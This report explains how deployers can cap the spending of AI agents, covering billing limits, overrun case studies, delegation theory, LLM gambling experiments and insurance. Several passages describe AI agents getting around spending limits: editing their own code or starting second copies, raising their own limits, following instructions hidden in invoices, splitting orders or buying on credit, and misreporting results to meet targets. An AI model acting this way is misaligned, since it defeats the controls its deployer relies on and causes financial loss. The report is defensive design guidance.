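
A spending limit can apply at any stage when the furniture maker's agent pays a $7,500 invoice. The model decides to pay based on its prompt, the written instructions it works from. A program around the model turns the decision into a request. If the company has a tool gateway, the gateway checks the request and forwards it using a bank login that the agent cannot access. The bank or card issuer then authorises and settles the payment. The model's provider separately charges the company for using the model.

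| Where the limit sits | Example | Who or what can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Spend no more than $20,000 a day" | The agent, if it miscounts or obeys instructions hidden in an invoice |
| Agent's own code | A counter that stops the program | The developer, or an agent that can edit its files or start a second copy of itself |
| Tool gateway | A ledger that checks each payment before forwarding it | The gateway's administrators, or an agent with another way to pay |
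| Wallet, card or bank account | A card limit, or an account that holds only $20,000 | The account holder or the bank |
| Model provider's account | A monthly limit on the model bill | Staff who manage the account, or the provider |

A spending limit stated only in the prompt cannot block a payment, so it is not a cap. A counter in the agent's code does block payments, but many agents can write and run code and could disable it. A limit is hard only if the agent can neither change it nor pay by another route. *AI Agents Bypassed Spending Limits* (Jungco, 2026) reports tests in which agents raised their own limits because they had access to the approval process.

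Limits applied close to the money, such as a bank's, are the hardest to get around, but they work with the least information. The bank can see $7,500 going to an account number, but not the order behind the invoice or the $9,000 of timber that the agent has ordered and not yet paid for. A payment gateway can record both if its checks are specific enough. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a security test in which an AI assistant copied a company's private code to the testers' own GitHub account. The company had approved GitHub as a destination without specifying which accounts. A payment gateway that approved any account at a supplier's bank would have the same weakness. The furniture maker therefore needs a gateway that tracks its orders, and a bank limit in case the gateway fails.

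### Limits on the model bill

Model providers offer the most developed spending controls, but like any token budget, they cap only the bill for using the model. The table compares the limits described in OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Anthropic's *Rate limits* and Mistral's *Manage Workspace usage and limits*. A workspace is a section of a company's account with its own limits.

| Control | What happens at the limit | Who can raise it |
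|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Somebody gets a notification and requests continue | Not applicable, because it blocks nothing |
| OpenAI hard limit for a project or organisation | OpenAI refuses requests until the next month | Staff with permission to manage the settings |
| Anthropic tier cap of $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month | Anthropic pauses the account until the next month | Anthropic |
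| Lower limit that a customer sets with Anthropic | Anthropic refuses requests until the limit resets | The customer's administrators |
| Mistral workspace limit | Mistral suspends the workspace until the next month | The customer's administrators |

The first two rows are easy to confuse in a settings menu. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes an older description of a project's "monthly budget" that only triggered alerts. Even the current hard limit takes a moment to act, and OpenAI warns that spending can slightly exceed it.

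The spending ceilings that providers assign are a poor substitute for a limit the company chooses. OpenAI automatically moves customers to higher tiers as they spend more. At Anthropic, a growing customer's ceiling might rise from $1,000 to $200,000 a month without any change in how much the customer can afford to lose, and the custom tier has no standard monthly cap. Prepaid credit limits spending because usage stops when it runs out. However, Anthropic offers an auto-reload setting that buys more credit whenever the balance gets low, and a company that turns it on also needs a monthly cap.

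A spending limit can also fail to cover the agents it is meant for. According to Anthropic, a limit on a customer's default workspace might not count or stop sessions of its Managed Agents service. The organisation-wide limit does cover them, so the customer should set that one first and use workspace limits to divide it up.

Shorter windows are also available. Anthropic offers a gateway, which a company runs between its developers and the model, with daily and weekly limits as well as monthly ones. Three of its settings matter for a risk budget:

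- A limit for a group applies to each member separately. With a limit of $500 a month, 50 developers can spend $25,000.
- The gateway checks a developer's past spending before each request but adds the new cost only after the response. If a developer has $1 left and 40 agents each send a $2 request at the same moment, all 40 could pass the check and cost $80.
- If the gateway cannot reach its database within two seconds, it lets the request through. A company can choose to block requests instead.

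When a database fault makes it impossible to check a spending cap, letting requests through is a reasonable default for model bills, since blocking them would stop everyone's work. A payment gateway should block payments instead, because paying invoices a day late usually does less harm than a day of payments without a limit.

Unlike limits in the agent's code, provider limits apply to all use of the account, including use by thieves. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that criminals with stolen credentials have run up charges of more than $100,000 in a single day at some companies, whose own agents may have stayed within their budgets.

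### Limits on what an agent can buy

Cloudflare, an internet services company, lets agents open accounts and buy its services through the payment company Stripe. Stripe sends the seller a payment token, so the agent never receives a card number. By default, an agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider, so an agent that used 20 providers could spend $2,000 a month. According to Prisma, a database company that sells through the same system, users can instead set a single cap across all providers on a page run by Stripe. The page is outside the agent's code, but an agent that controls a browser already logged in to Stripe might still be able to reach it.

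According to PPC Land, users who want a higher limit can set budget alerts on their Cloudflare account. They could then lose more money, and unless they also set a new cap, their only protection would be a warning.

A cap on payments may not cap what the company owes. Suppose an agent with a $100 budget rents a server at $10 an hour and leaves it running. The budget runs out after ten hours, but if the contract allows the provider to keep charging, the company owes for the additional hours too. The company needs either a provider that shuts the server down when the money runs out or a gateway that deducts the cost of the longest permitted rental from the budget before the rental starts.

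In April 2025 the card networks Visa and Mastercard each announced a programme that gives agents a token in place of the card number. Visa said cardholders would be able to set spending limits and conditions. The issuer applies a card limit when it authorises a purchase, but merchants such as hotels and restaurants sometimes add items afterwards, making the final charge somewhat higher.

The simplest hard cap is to give the agent its own bank account with a limited balance. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* relays this advice for shopping agents. The furniture maker could top up such an account to $20,000 each morning. It would have to turn off overdrafts and automatic transfers from its main account, since either would let the agent spend more than that in a day. The account would not limit orders placed on credit.

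### Records of consent

Google's Agent Payments Protocol is instead meant to prove what the user agreed to. The user, or software acting for them, signs a digital mandate describing the purchase. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains that the protocol's records can show what information each participant received, which helps in disputes over charges.

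In Fortune's example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of a valid order, the payment service has a record of the charge, and only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The retailer accepted an access token that the user may have approved weeks earlier.

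Fortune lists what a fuller system would need: proof of which user gave which agent the task, limits specific to that task, links between the companies' records, a check before each action, and records that reveal tampering. Of these, only the check before each action can prevent a loss, and it needs the task's limits to check against. The rest help settle who should pay for a loss. A maximum price in a mandate stops a payment only if the merchant, wallet or bank checks the payment against it before the money moves.

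Proposed American legislation has the same emphasis. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents that act for users to record their actions in real time. It would also direct the standards agency NIST to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. Such records would help the furniture maker in a lawsuit, but it should not raise its cap because of them, since even perfect evidence that an agent overspent does not return the money.

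### A catalogue of overruns

The best public evidence on how agents overspend comes from Khan, who collected fault reports from GitHub, a site where developers share software. He began with agent projects that had at least 1,000 stars (a measure of popularity) and either offered a budget setting or had a reported overrun. He then searched their fault reports for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". He kept 110 of the 167 candidates, drawn from 21 frameworks. Sixty-three were confirmed overruns. The others were mostly requests for a budget feature or maintainers' admissions that their project had no such feature or had one that did not work.

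| Cause | Reports out of 110 |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries of a failed step | 27 |
| Missing or incorrect cost figures | 22 |
| Prompts that keep growing | 13 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 |
| No budget feature | 12 |
| Sub-agents that multiply the work or share a budget badly | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently drops | 6 |
| Images and other media that use far more tokens than expected | 6 |

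The exact counts deserve little weight because the two people who sorted the reports by cause agreed only moderately, scoring 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. They agreed much more, at 0.84, on the type of report, such as a fixed fault or a feature request.

Most of the causes are ordinary programming faults, with no attacker involved. The 22 reports about cost figures are troubling because an alert based on a wrong figure may never go off. The sums were mostly modest. The largest confirmed loss was about $2,150, and one user of Anthropic's coding agent spent $235 in four days.

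Khan warns that the catalogue cannot show how common overruns are, because he chose projects partly for having them. To see whether the pattern appeared elsewhere, he also looked at 20 popular agent projects chosen without budget-related search terms, and found similar reports in 12. This figure counts projects, not users or tasks, so a project with a million users and one complaint would be among the 12. He found no case where a limit prevented the overrun before anyone paid, which is to be expected because people rarely file fault reports about limits that worked.

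Khan's experiments are more useful for choosing a control. In one, five existing tools all let an agent stuck in a retry loop exceed its budget in all 30 runs. Three of them limited the number of steps, which does little to limit cost when a single step can be expensive. In a related test with other models, spending under step limits reached as much as 14 times the budget. The other two tools tracked dollars but checked the total after each call, so they stopped one call too late. Khan's own software, which sets aside an estimated cost before each call, never exceeded the budget. The 30 runs were nearly identical, so they provide little more evidence than a single run, but the software also stayed within the limit in a further 160 runs with more random variation.

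Khan also varied the budget in the experiment where three parallel agents overspent a shared counter in all 30 runs. The three calls used 69 units in total, so the faulty counter failed at budgets of 50 and 60 but not at 69 or 100. A developer who tested the code with a large budget would have concluded that it worked. Tests of a cap should therefore use a budget too small for the work, with several agents spending at once.

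Khan's software is written in Rust, a programming language that can reject the faulty version before the program runs. An ordinary counter with a proper lock, which makes each agent wait its turn, kept to the budget just as well, so Rust's advantage is that it prevents the programmer from forgetting the lock.

Setting money aside in advance can lead to refused tasks while part of the budget goes unspent. Khan's default estimate reserved four to six times what calls cost. In a live test with a budget of five cents and 40 small tasks, the software allowed 22 tasks, refused 18 and left about a cent unspent. Estimates are also unreliable for models with billed hidden reasoning, because the length of the visible answer does not limit the bill. For those models, Khan recommends the provider's own controls as the main limit. Caps are easier to enforce at a payment gateway than on token use, because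 the price is already on the invoice.

### The accounting agent

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes a much larger loss than any in Khan's catalogue. Churchill (2026) recounts the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A global financial company had an agent that looked for errors in its accounting ledger and could both read and change its billing databases. The agent found a corrupted null value, an entry that should have marked missing data. The tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the problem. In less than an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 expensive calls to outside services, cost the company about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

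The agent spent about $3 a call and more than $800 a minute. Even if the company had received an alert immediately, a ten-minute delay in reading it and stopping the agent would have cost over $8,000. A rate limit might not have helped either. The agent averaged at least 250 calls a minute, while Anthropic, for comparison, allows customers on its lowest standard tier at least 1,000 a minute for each model.

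A hard cap on the whole account would have applied before each call, much like a broker's pre-trade checks, but a cap large enough for a global company would have stopped the agent late. At $50,000 an hour, the agent would have taken four hours to reach a monthly limit of $200,000. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* instead recommends separate budgets for each cycle of an agent's reasoning, each task and each day. On AWS's five-level maturity scale, a company that relies mainly on account budgets and alerts is at the second level, and automatic cutoffs come at the third. A $20 budget for the accounting task would have stopped the agent after about six calls. If that limit had failed, a daily budget of $2,000 would have stopped it within about three minutes.

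AWS also prefers to slow an agent down gradually so that it can finish useful work, and considers sudden shutdown cruder. This is reasonable when an agent is just busy, but risky when it is malfunctioning. At a tenth of its speed, the accounting agent would still have cost $5,000 an hour, or $300,000 over a 60-hour weekend. Throttling is therefore safe only with a hard cutoff as a backup, which AWS includes in its layers. It protects payments even less, because a fraudster can still collect $20,000 in instalments.

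Churchill, whose own company runs agents unattended, also concludes that an agent should stop and ask a person when it meets an error it cannot resolve, and that an agent checking a ledger should be able to propose changes but not make them. The second restriction matters because spending caps don't measure damage to live transactions. A $20 budget would probably have reduced that damage by ending the task early, but an agent can corrupt a database in six calls.

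### Who pays for an unwanted purchase under the cap

Suppose the furniture maker's agent orders $7,500 of the wrong hinges. The order is within the $20,000 cap, and every system works as designed. In most cases the company will have to pay for the hinges unless the supplier agrees to take them back.

For consumers, Kiplinger compares an agent to a person you have lent your credit card to. The bank treats the purchase as authorised even if the agent bought the wrong thing. This account relies on Aaron Painter, whose company, Nametag, sells identity checks and would benefit if agents needed more of them. But it fits the American rules on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, under which a transfer by someone the customer gave access to generally does not count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The rules refer to a "person",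 and it is not settled how they apply to software. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections murky.

According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only credit card provider that currently offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI. Otherwise, users have the ordinary remedies, such as returning the goods or disputing the charge in writing. They can also prevent further orders by quickly revoking the agent's access.

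A business usually has less protection than a consumer. In most American states, a company that has agreed on a reasonable security procedure with its bank is generally responsible for any payment order that passes the procedure, provided the bank followed it in good faith. An agent that holds the company's login will pass the procedure every time. The company might sue the agent's developer, but it would need a contract that makes the developer liable and records showing that the agent departed from its instructions.

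The furniture maker should therefore assume it will bear any loss up to its cap, and choose the cap accordingly. It can reduce that loss by buying from suppliers that accept returns, but each order should still count against the cap at full price until the refund arrives.

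## How agents respond to a cap

A cap also changes how an agent behaves. If the furniture maker limits timber orders to $8,000 each, an agent that wanted $10,000 of timber might order less, place a second order or buy on credit from a supplier the limit does not cover. Economists model this as a game between a principal, who sets the rules, and an agent, who knows more about each case but may have different aims. Here the deployer is the principal and sets the cap first, then the agent picks the permitted action that best serves its aims. An AI agent's aims come from its training and instructions, and the deployer can't inspect them directly.

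### Capping a biased agent

In the 1970s the economist Bengt Holmström asked how much freedom a principal should give a well-informed but biased agent when the principal can't pay the agent to behave differently. The answer is often interval delegation, in which the agent may choose any amount within a range, such as up to a cap.

Suppose the furniture maker's agent always wants to order $1,000 more timber than the company would, to avoid running short. The amounts it wants are spread evenly between zero and $10,000, and the cost of a wrong order grows with the square of the error. The best cap is then $8,000. It limits the order only when the agent wants between $8,000 and $10,000, and in those cases the company would want between $7,000 and $9,000, or $8,000 on average. Below the cap, the company accepts the extra $1,000 because only the agent knows what each job needs.

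*Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) shows with an example that that figure depends on how the needs are distributed. Suppose the agent wants either $5,000 or $10,000, with equal probability. The company could permit only orders of exactly $4,000 or $9,000. The agent would take the nearer amount each time, which is what the company wants, and no cap does as well.

A deployer that knows nothing about the distribution gets little help from a fixed rule. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fixed rule has a smaller worst-case regret than the better of two extremes, letting the agent choose freely or fixing the amount in advance. Any rule that responds to the agent's knowledge will in some case let it have exactly what it wants, and the deployer then bears the full bias. The formula from Hu and colleagues gives an intermediate cap, but in their model losses grow in proportion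 to the money misspent.

Random limits can do better than fixed ones. When the bias is half the range of possible needs, the best fixed rule has a worst-case regret of 0.25, measured as a squared error on a scale from 0 to 1. The best random rule in the paper by He and colleagues lowers this to about 0.17. Jia finds that if the principal knows only the average need, and that average exceeds the bias, the best rule is a cap drawn at random and announced before the agent acts. A company could draw each day's cap this way, keeping every possible draw below its ceiling. But both papers model a single decision, and an agent that can postpone an order could wait for a day with a higher cap.

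### One large purchase for two orders

Sharing one limit across several decisions can make better use of what the agent knows. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, give the example of people voting on an issue. If strong feelings count for more, everyone will claim to have them. With two issues, the organiser can instead ask each voter which one matters more, so exaggerating no longer helps.

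The same approach works for purchases. Suppose the agent has to order timber for two jobs. Each order can be large or small, and the company permits at most one large order. If a job needs a lot of timber, a large order is worth $3,000 more to the company than a small one. If it doesn't, a large order is worth $2,000 less. Each job has a 50% chance of needing a lot of timber, independently of the other. The agent knows what each job needs, but its bias adds $4,000 to the value it puts on any large order, so without the cap it would always place two large orders.

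| What the jobs need | Gain from two large orders | Gain from one large order | Gain if the company knew the needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both need a lot | $6,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| One needs a lot | $1,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Neither does | −$4,000 | −$2,000 | $0 |
| Average | $1,000 | $1,750 | $3,000 |

The agent gives its one large purchase to the job that needs it more, as the company would. The $4,000 bias doesn't affect this choice because it applies equally to both orders, so the company doesn't have to know how large the bias is.

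*Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) shows when rules like this are the best available. The principal doesn't know the agent's aims, so it judges each rule by how well the rule would work with the worst agent it might have. If the principal knows only that the agent agrees that greater needs deserve larger amounts, and the agent sees every case before acting, the best rule is the quota in the example, which fixes how many times the agent uses each amount.

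If the principal also knows that the bias is the same in every decision, it can fix only the total and let the agent divide it freely. Let a be the amount ordered, θ the amount the company would want and λ the bias. The agent's payoff from one order is

−(a − θ − λ)² = −(a − θ)² + 2λa − 2λθ − λ²

The first term on the right is the company's own payoff, and the last two don't depend on the order. When the terms are summed over all the orders, the bias affects the agent's choice only through 2λ times the total. Once the total is fixed, the agent does best by dividing it exactly as the company would. In the worst case, the company gains nothing by leaving the total open, because an agent with a large enough bias would push it to one extreme whatever the jobs needed.

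Unlike this rule, a risk budget sets a maximum and doesn't require the agent to spend it, but an agent biased towards spending will use it all anyway. *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) finds that a ceiling on the weighted average of the amounts can be optimal when the bias is constant. An agent biased towards spending too little would leave some jobs short of timber, but it wouldn't risk losses beyond the company's capacity.

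### Which conditions AI agents meet

These results depend on the agent making many similar decisions. In the example with two orders, one order in four is the wrong size on average. With 100 orders and a quota of 50 large ones, only about 4% would be the wrong size. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) derive a similar figure in *Quota Mechanisms* for a doctor with 100 patients and a prescription quota, where on average at most five patients get the wrong medication. An agent that pays routine invoices makes enough decisions, but one that signs two leases a year does not. The decisions should also be independent. If a supplier announces a shortage, every job may need a large order at once, and the quota will block orders the company wants.

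The deployer also has to know how often each kind of need arises. Frankel considers the worst case only over the agent's aims and assumes that the distribution of needs is known. Ball and Kattwinkel show that a small mistake does limited harm. If the quota understates the need for a drug by one percentage point and the doctor has many patients, fewer than 2% of them get the wrong prescription. The furniture maker can probably estimate from its old orders how often it will need a lot of timber, but those orders are much weaker evidence of how often it will meet a fraudster.

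Whoever sets a cap must also know the stakes, which is a problem for anything without a face value. For example, a quota of one deletion that treats all deletions alike could lead the agent to delete the customer database.

The hardest condition to meet is that the agent ranks cases as the deployer does. When orders arrive one at a time, the two can agree that large needs matter more than medium ones, and medium ones more than small ones, and still choose differently. The working-paper version of *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) gives an example in which the first job has a medium need. The deployer considers this almost as unimportant as a small need, while the agent considers it almost as important as a large one. The deployer would save the large purchase for the second job, but the agent uses it at once. Deciding one order at a time reduces the benefit of delegation even when the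 two agree. With two orders and evenly spread needs, a fixed total captures 50% of the possible benefit if the agent sees both orders before deciding, but only 25% if it doesn't.

A hijacked agent fails this condition completely. If an invoice contains hidden instructions, the agent may rank the fraudster's request above every genuine one and give him the only large purchase. The quota still limits the company's loss to that purchase, but it no longer directs money where the company needs it. In the related case of delegation without limits, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that handing an agent every decision makes sense only when its values are almost perfectly aligned with the principal's.

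### Gambling when losses stop counting

Suppose a trading firm halts its agent after losses of $10,000 and scores it on its final result, with −$10,000 as the lowest possible score. After losing $9,000, the agent finds a trade that is equally likely to gain $5,000 or lose $8,000. The firm would lose $1,500 on average, but the agent's score would end at either −$4,000 or −$10,000, an average improvement of $2,000.

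Adam Smith argued in 1776 that shareholders who could lose only their share would join ventures they would never risk their whole fortune on. *Outside options and risk attitude* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) proves more generally that giving a decision-maker a fallback that replaces bad outcomes always makes their choices less risk-averse.

An AI agent has no money of its own to protect, so the argument applies only if its training or instructions reward it in this way. The firm can remove the incentive by counting losses in full, including any beyond the limit. A hard cap on exposure also helps, because it would count the trade as $8,000 of exposure and block it, since only $1,000 is left. The agent could still gamble the last $1,000 if it expected the firm to withdraw that money anyway.

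Language models can also gamble badly without any such incentive. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 each to play a simulated slot machine on which they would lose an average of 10% of every bet. The models could stop at any time. When every bet was $10, they went bankrupt in 0% to 3% of games, depending on the model. When they could choose bets from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72% of games.

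Larger bets explain only part of this. In another test, three of the models had to bet the maximum in one group of games and could bet any amount up to it in the other. They went bankrupt more often when they could choose the amount, at all four maximums. To find out why, Lee and colleagues added one freedom at a time for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

| How the bet was set | Games that ended in bankruptcy |
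|---|---|
| The game set it at $70 | 2% |
| The model chose once, up to $70 | 5% |
| The model chose again each round, up to $70 | 85% |
| The model chose again each round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

The model usually stopped after its first loss when the bet was fixed, but it played about 16 rounds when it could choose a new amount. A limit on the size of each purchase may therefore do little to stop an agent from spending its whole budget. A deployer could require a person's approval for further spending after a loss, for instance before the agent reorders from a supplier that failed to deliver. The deployer should also avoid letting the agent set its own profit target, since doing so raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36% in a second game.

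The six models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small or inexpensive and are now well out of date. Their bankruptcy rates probably don't carry over to current agents, but the experiment would be cheap to repeat on whichever model a deployer plans to use.

Live trading provides weaker evidence. In late 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures in a contest called Alpha Arena. Four lost money in under three weeks, and the worst lost more than 60%. Because each model had only one account, the results don't show whether the losses came from bad judgment or bad luck.

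### Spending what is left before a refill

If unspent money disappears when the budget refills, a spender gains from any purchase that has some value. The incentive to spend is stronger if spending less this month shrinks next month's budget. The economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found in 2017 that US federal agencies spent nearly five times as much on contracts in the last week of the budget year as in an average week, and that the technology projects they bought then were of lower quality.

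There is little evidence that AI agents rush to spend a budget before it expires, and one simulation points the other way. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi and Pudasaini, 2026), 100 agents earned wages, ran businesses and set prices in a simulated Nepalese town. Twenty of them received a cash transfer of 5,000 rupees and still held 96.7% of it long afterwards. But this money didn't expire, so they had no reason to hurry. Changing the underlying model also changed every outcome measured, so agents running on another model might have spent more.

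Letting the agent carry unspent money forward would remove its reason to hurry, but would also increase how much the company could lose at once. If the furniture maker's agent spent nothing for four days, it could spend $100,000 on the fifth. The company could limit the carryover to a small amount, or it could avoid rewarding the agent for using the budget and check whether purchases rise just before each refill.

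### Favouring what the budget does not count

An agent can shift towards actions its budget doesn't count, even without bad intentions. Suppose it has $2,000 left today and a job needs $7,500 of timber. If the ledger counts only payments, the agent can stay within its budget by ordering on 30 days' credit, but the company still owes the $7,500. The agent might also split the order into amounts too small to count, or reword a refused request and submit it again.

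A cap on one category can push spending into others. Galperti (2015), in *Delegating Resource Allocation*, studies an agent that divides limited resources among several categories. He finds that the best policy may limit a category on which principal and agent agree, to reduce the effects of their disagreement about other categories. The furniture maker should therefore watch its other spending after it caps, say, express delivery.

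Agents can also misreport results to meet a target. In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) simulated a coffee trade in which six agents run farms, roasters and shops for 90 days, and tested whether agents under pressure to hit targets inflate their figures. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) puts 11 models in charge of a simulated lender that starts with $15 million and must get through 11 years of booms and recessions. These simulations test how well agents run a business, not how they respond to different caps, but a deployer could adapt them by varying the budget and recording which actions the budget doesn't count become more common. The deployer should calculate the results from bank records, since an agent's own reports could hide the problem.

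### Telling the agent about its budget

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on caps themselves, which used token budgets. In 5,835 runs, agents based on two open models tried to fix bugs in short programs. Some runs had an enforced cap and others didn't. Separately, some agents received a sentence stating the budget. Because adding any sentence to a prompt can change a model's behaviour, another group received an unrelated sentence describing the task as one item in a batch of evaluations.

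In the main test, an agent tried each of 136 tasks four times under each condition. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts at a fix.

| Condition | Runs that fixed the bug | Tokens used per fix |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, budget not stated | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| No cap, budget stated | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap, unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
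| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Enforcing the cap cut the success rate by 20 percentage points and reduced the tokens used per fix to about a twelfth. Most of the saving probably came from abandoning hopeless runs. Without the cap, a quarter of the runs continued until they reached a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, and these must account for most of the tokens used. A somewhat looser cap might therefore keep much of the saving while losing fewer fixes. On a smaller set of tasks, the success rate was 63% with enough tokens for one attempt and 82% with enough for four.

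Telling agents their budget didn't help. Nabi and colleagues found that stating the cap raised the success rate by 4.4 points compared with adding no sentence, but adding an unrelated sentence raised it by 7.2 points, so the gain can't be credited to knowing the budget. The success rate was 2.8 points lower for agents told the budget than for those given the unrelated sentence, a difference that could be due to chance. With a tighter cap, it was 4.2 points lower. A running countdown of remaining tokens made no difference either.

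The second row of the table shows the risk of relying on a prompt alone. Agents that were told they had 1,532 tokens, but had no enforced limit, used an average of 9,281, about six times as many.

The results may not extend far beyond small coding tasks. The main model was a compressed open one with 30 billion parameters, and the second fixed only 11% of bugs without a cap and none with one. Stronger models may follow budget instructions better. Larger projects also require an agent to explore before it changes anything, so a tight cap could end the work before the first attempt. Nabi and colleagues tested only one unrelated sentence, and its mention of evaluations may have affected the agents.

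Tokens are also hard for an agent to count in advance, whereas a purchasing agent can read the price on an invoice. Commands are easy to count too, and a live count restrained the teams in Heng's experiment, though not enough to replace enforcement. Each of Nabi and colleagues' runs also had a single task with its own cap, so the agent never had to choose which task should get the budget. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's theory, a quota helps mainly by making the agent choose, and an agent can't save its one large purchase for a better case if it doesn't know it has only one. The furniture maker should probably tell its agent how much of its budget is left, provided the payment gateway enforces the cap even if the agent ignores it.

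## Insuring losses that a cap does not stop

The furniture maker's $20,000 daily cap does not limit its losses from a leak of customers' bank details or a false promise that a cot is safe. Insurance can move part of such a loss to someone else. How much it moves depends on five terms in the policy:

- The deductible is the part of each loss that the company pays first.
- The limit per event is the most the insurer will pay for one event.
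- The aggregate limit is the most it will pay in total over the policy period, usually a year.
- A sublimit is a lower limit for one type of loss.
- An exclusion removes a type of loss from the policy altogether.

For a loss that the policy covers, the insurer pays

min(max(loss − deductible, 0), limit)

until the payments reach the aggregate limit. Suppose the furniture maker buys a policy with a $10,000 deductible, a limit of $500,000 per event and an aggregate limit of $750,000. The policy has a $100,000 sublimit for regulators' investigations and excludes failures at the company that supplies the agent's model. The company then has a terrible year.

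| Loss, in order | Amount | Insurer pays | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's investigation | $130,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Leak of customers' bank details | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| False promise about a cot | $400,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Outage at the model's supplier | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total | $1,580,000 | $750,000 | $830,000 |

The limits protect the insurer, which cannot lose more than $750,000. The company has to pay everything above them, and its $830,000 share is more than four times its $200,000 loss capacity.

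A deployer should therefore choose an insurance limit by working out how much of a loss it would have to cover itself. To keep its share of a $1 million leak down to $50,000, the furniture maker needs a limit of at least $950,000 per event. That $50,000 comes out of the same loss capacity as any fraudulent payments, which leaves $150,000 for the spending budget and lowers the daily cap from $20,000 to $15,000. The company also needs enough cash to pay its bills while the insurer investigates the claim.

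The payment can also depend on how many events the policy counts. Suppose the agent gives 40 customers the same bad advice and each claims $15,000. If this counts as one event, the insurer pays $500,000. If it counts as 40, the company pays 40 deductibles and the insurer pays only $200,000. With two claims of $450,000, however, the company is better off if they count as two events, because the insurer then pays $750,000 instead of $500,000. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. They suggest that AI policies state in advance what makes several errors a single loss, such as a shared faulty dataset.

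### How insurers set limits when they cannot price

Selling many policies does not make an insurer's losses predictable if one cause can hit every customer. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a formula for what remains. Let q be the probability that a common cause, such as a faulty model update, strikes during the year. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

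q(1 − q) × (average claim if the cause strikes − average claim if it does not)²

Individual luck averages out across many customers, but a common cause affects them all at once. Suppose q is 1%, and the average claim is $1,000 in an ordinary year and $100,000 if the cause strikes. The expected claim is $1,990 per customer, but the standard deviation of the average claim stays above about $9,850 however many customers the insurer has. With 10,000 customers, an insurer that charged the expected claim would collect about $20 million and owe $1 billion in a year when the cause strikes.

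A limit of $20,000 per customer would reduce that $1 billion to at most $200 million, whatever the true value of q. An insurer can also start from the amount it is willing to lose to one cause. If it can afford to lose $100 million to a failure at one model provider, it can sell policies with $2 million limits to 50 companies that use that provider. This is the same arithmetic as adding up hard caps across a fleet of agents.

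The insurer first has to know which customers could suffer losses from the same cause. Trout and colleagues report that nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same models, tools or data sources. Three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing that agents run on, so two customers' agents may fail together even if they use different models.

Disaster scenarios help insurers find these connections. An insurer describes a specific event, such as a model update that makes purchasing agents accept forged invoices, and identifies the customers it would affect. It then estimates the largest plausible claim from each and compares the total with its capital. The insurance market Lloyd's of London and Cambridge researchers have done this for cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues want the same for AI, with each scenario including the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years. Nobody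 has the records to estimate that loss for agents, but an insurer can still add up the policy limits a scenario would exhaust.

For now, insurers mostly use low limits and exclusions, which Trout and colleagues call "blunt (but effective)". Many exclusions remove coverage for losses that start with the model's provider. Deployers can do least about these losses, and the exclusion is hard to apply. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the model may have invented an account number or the deployer may have set up the agent badly, and without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell which. A deployer that wants to win such a dispute has to keep those logs from the start.

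### State backstops

Some losses are too large for insurers to cover, even with limits. In the 1950s, American insurers would not cover nuclear power stations at a price the operators could pay. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 made cover possible by dividing the loss into layers. Today private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, and the whole nuclear industry shares roughly the next $13 billion. The government backs the rest, although the law leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims. Trout and colleagues say the arrangement gave insurers the confidence to take on more of the risk, and the government has made a modest profit from it.

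Before September 2001, insurers covered terrorism in ordinary property policies and charged little for it. After the attacks, they rushed to exclude it. Because banks required borrowers to have insurance, construction projects stopped and airlines grounded aircraft. In 2002 Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from future attacks. Under the programme's 2019 renewal, the government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, with an annual ceiling of $100 billion for the whole programme. Insurers returned to the market, but Trout and colleagues describe the programme as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness.

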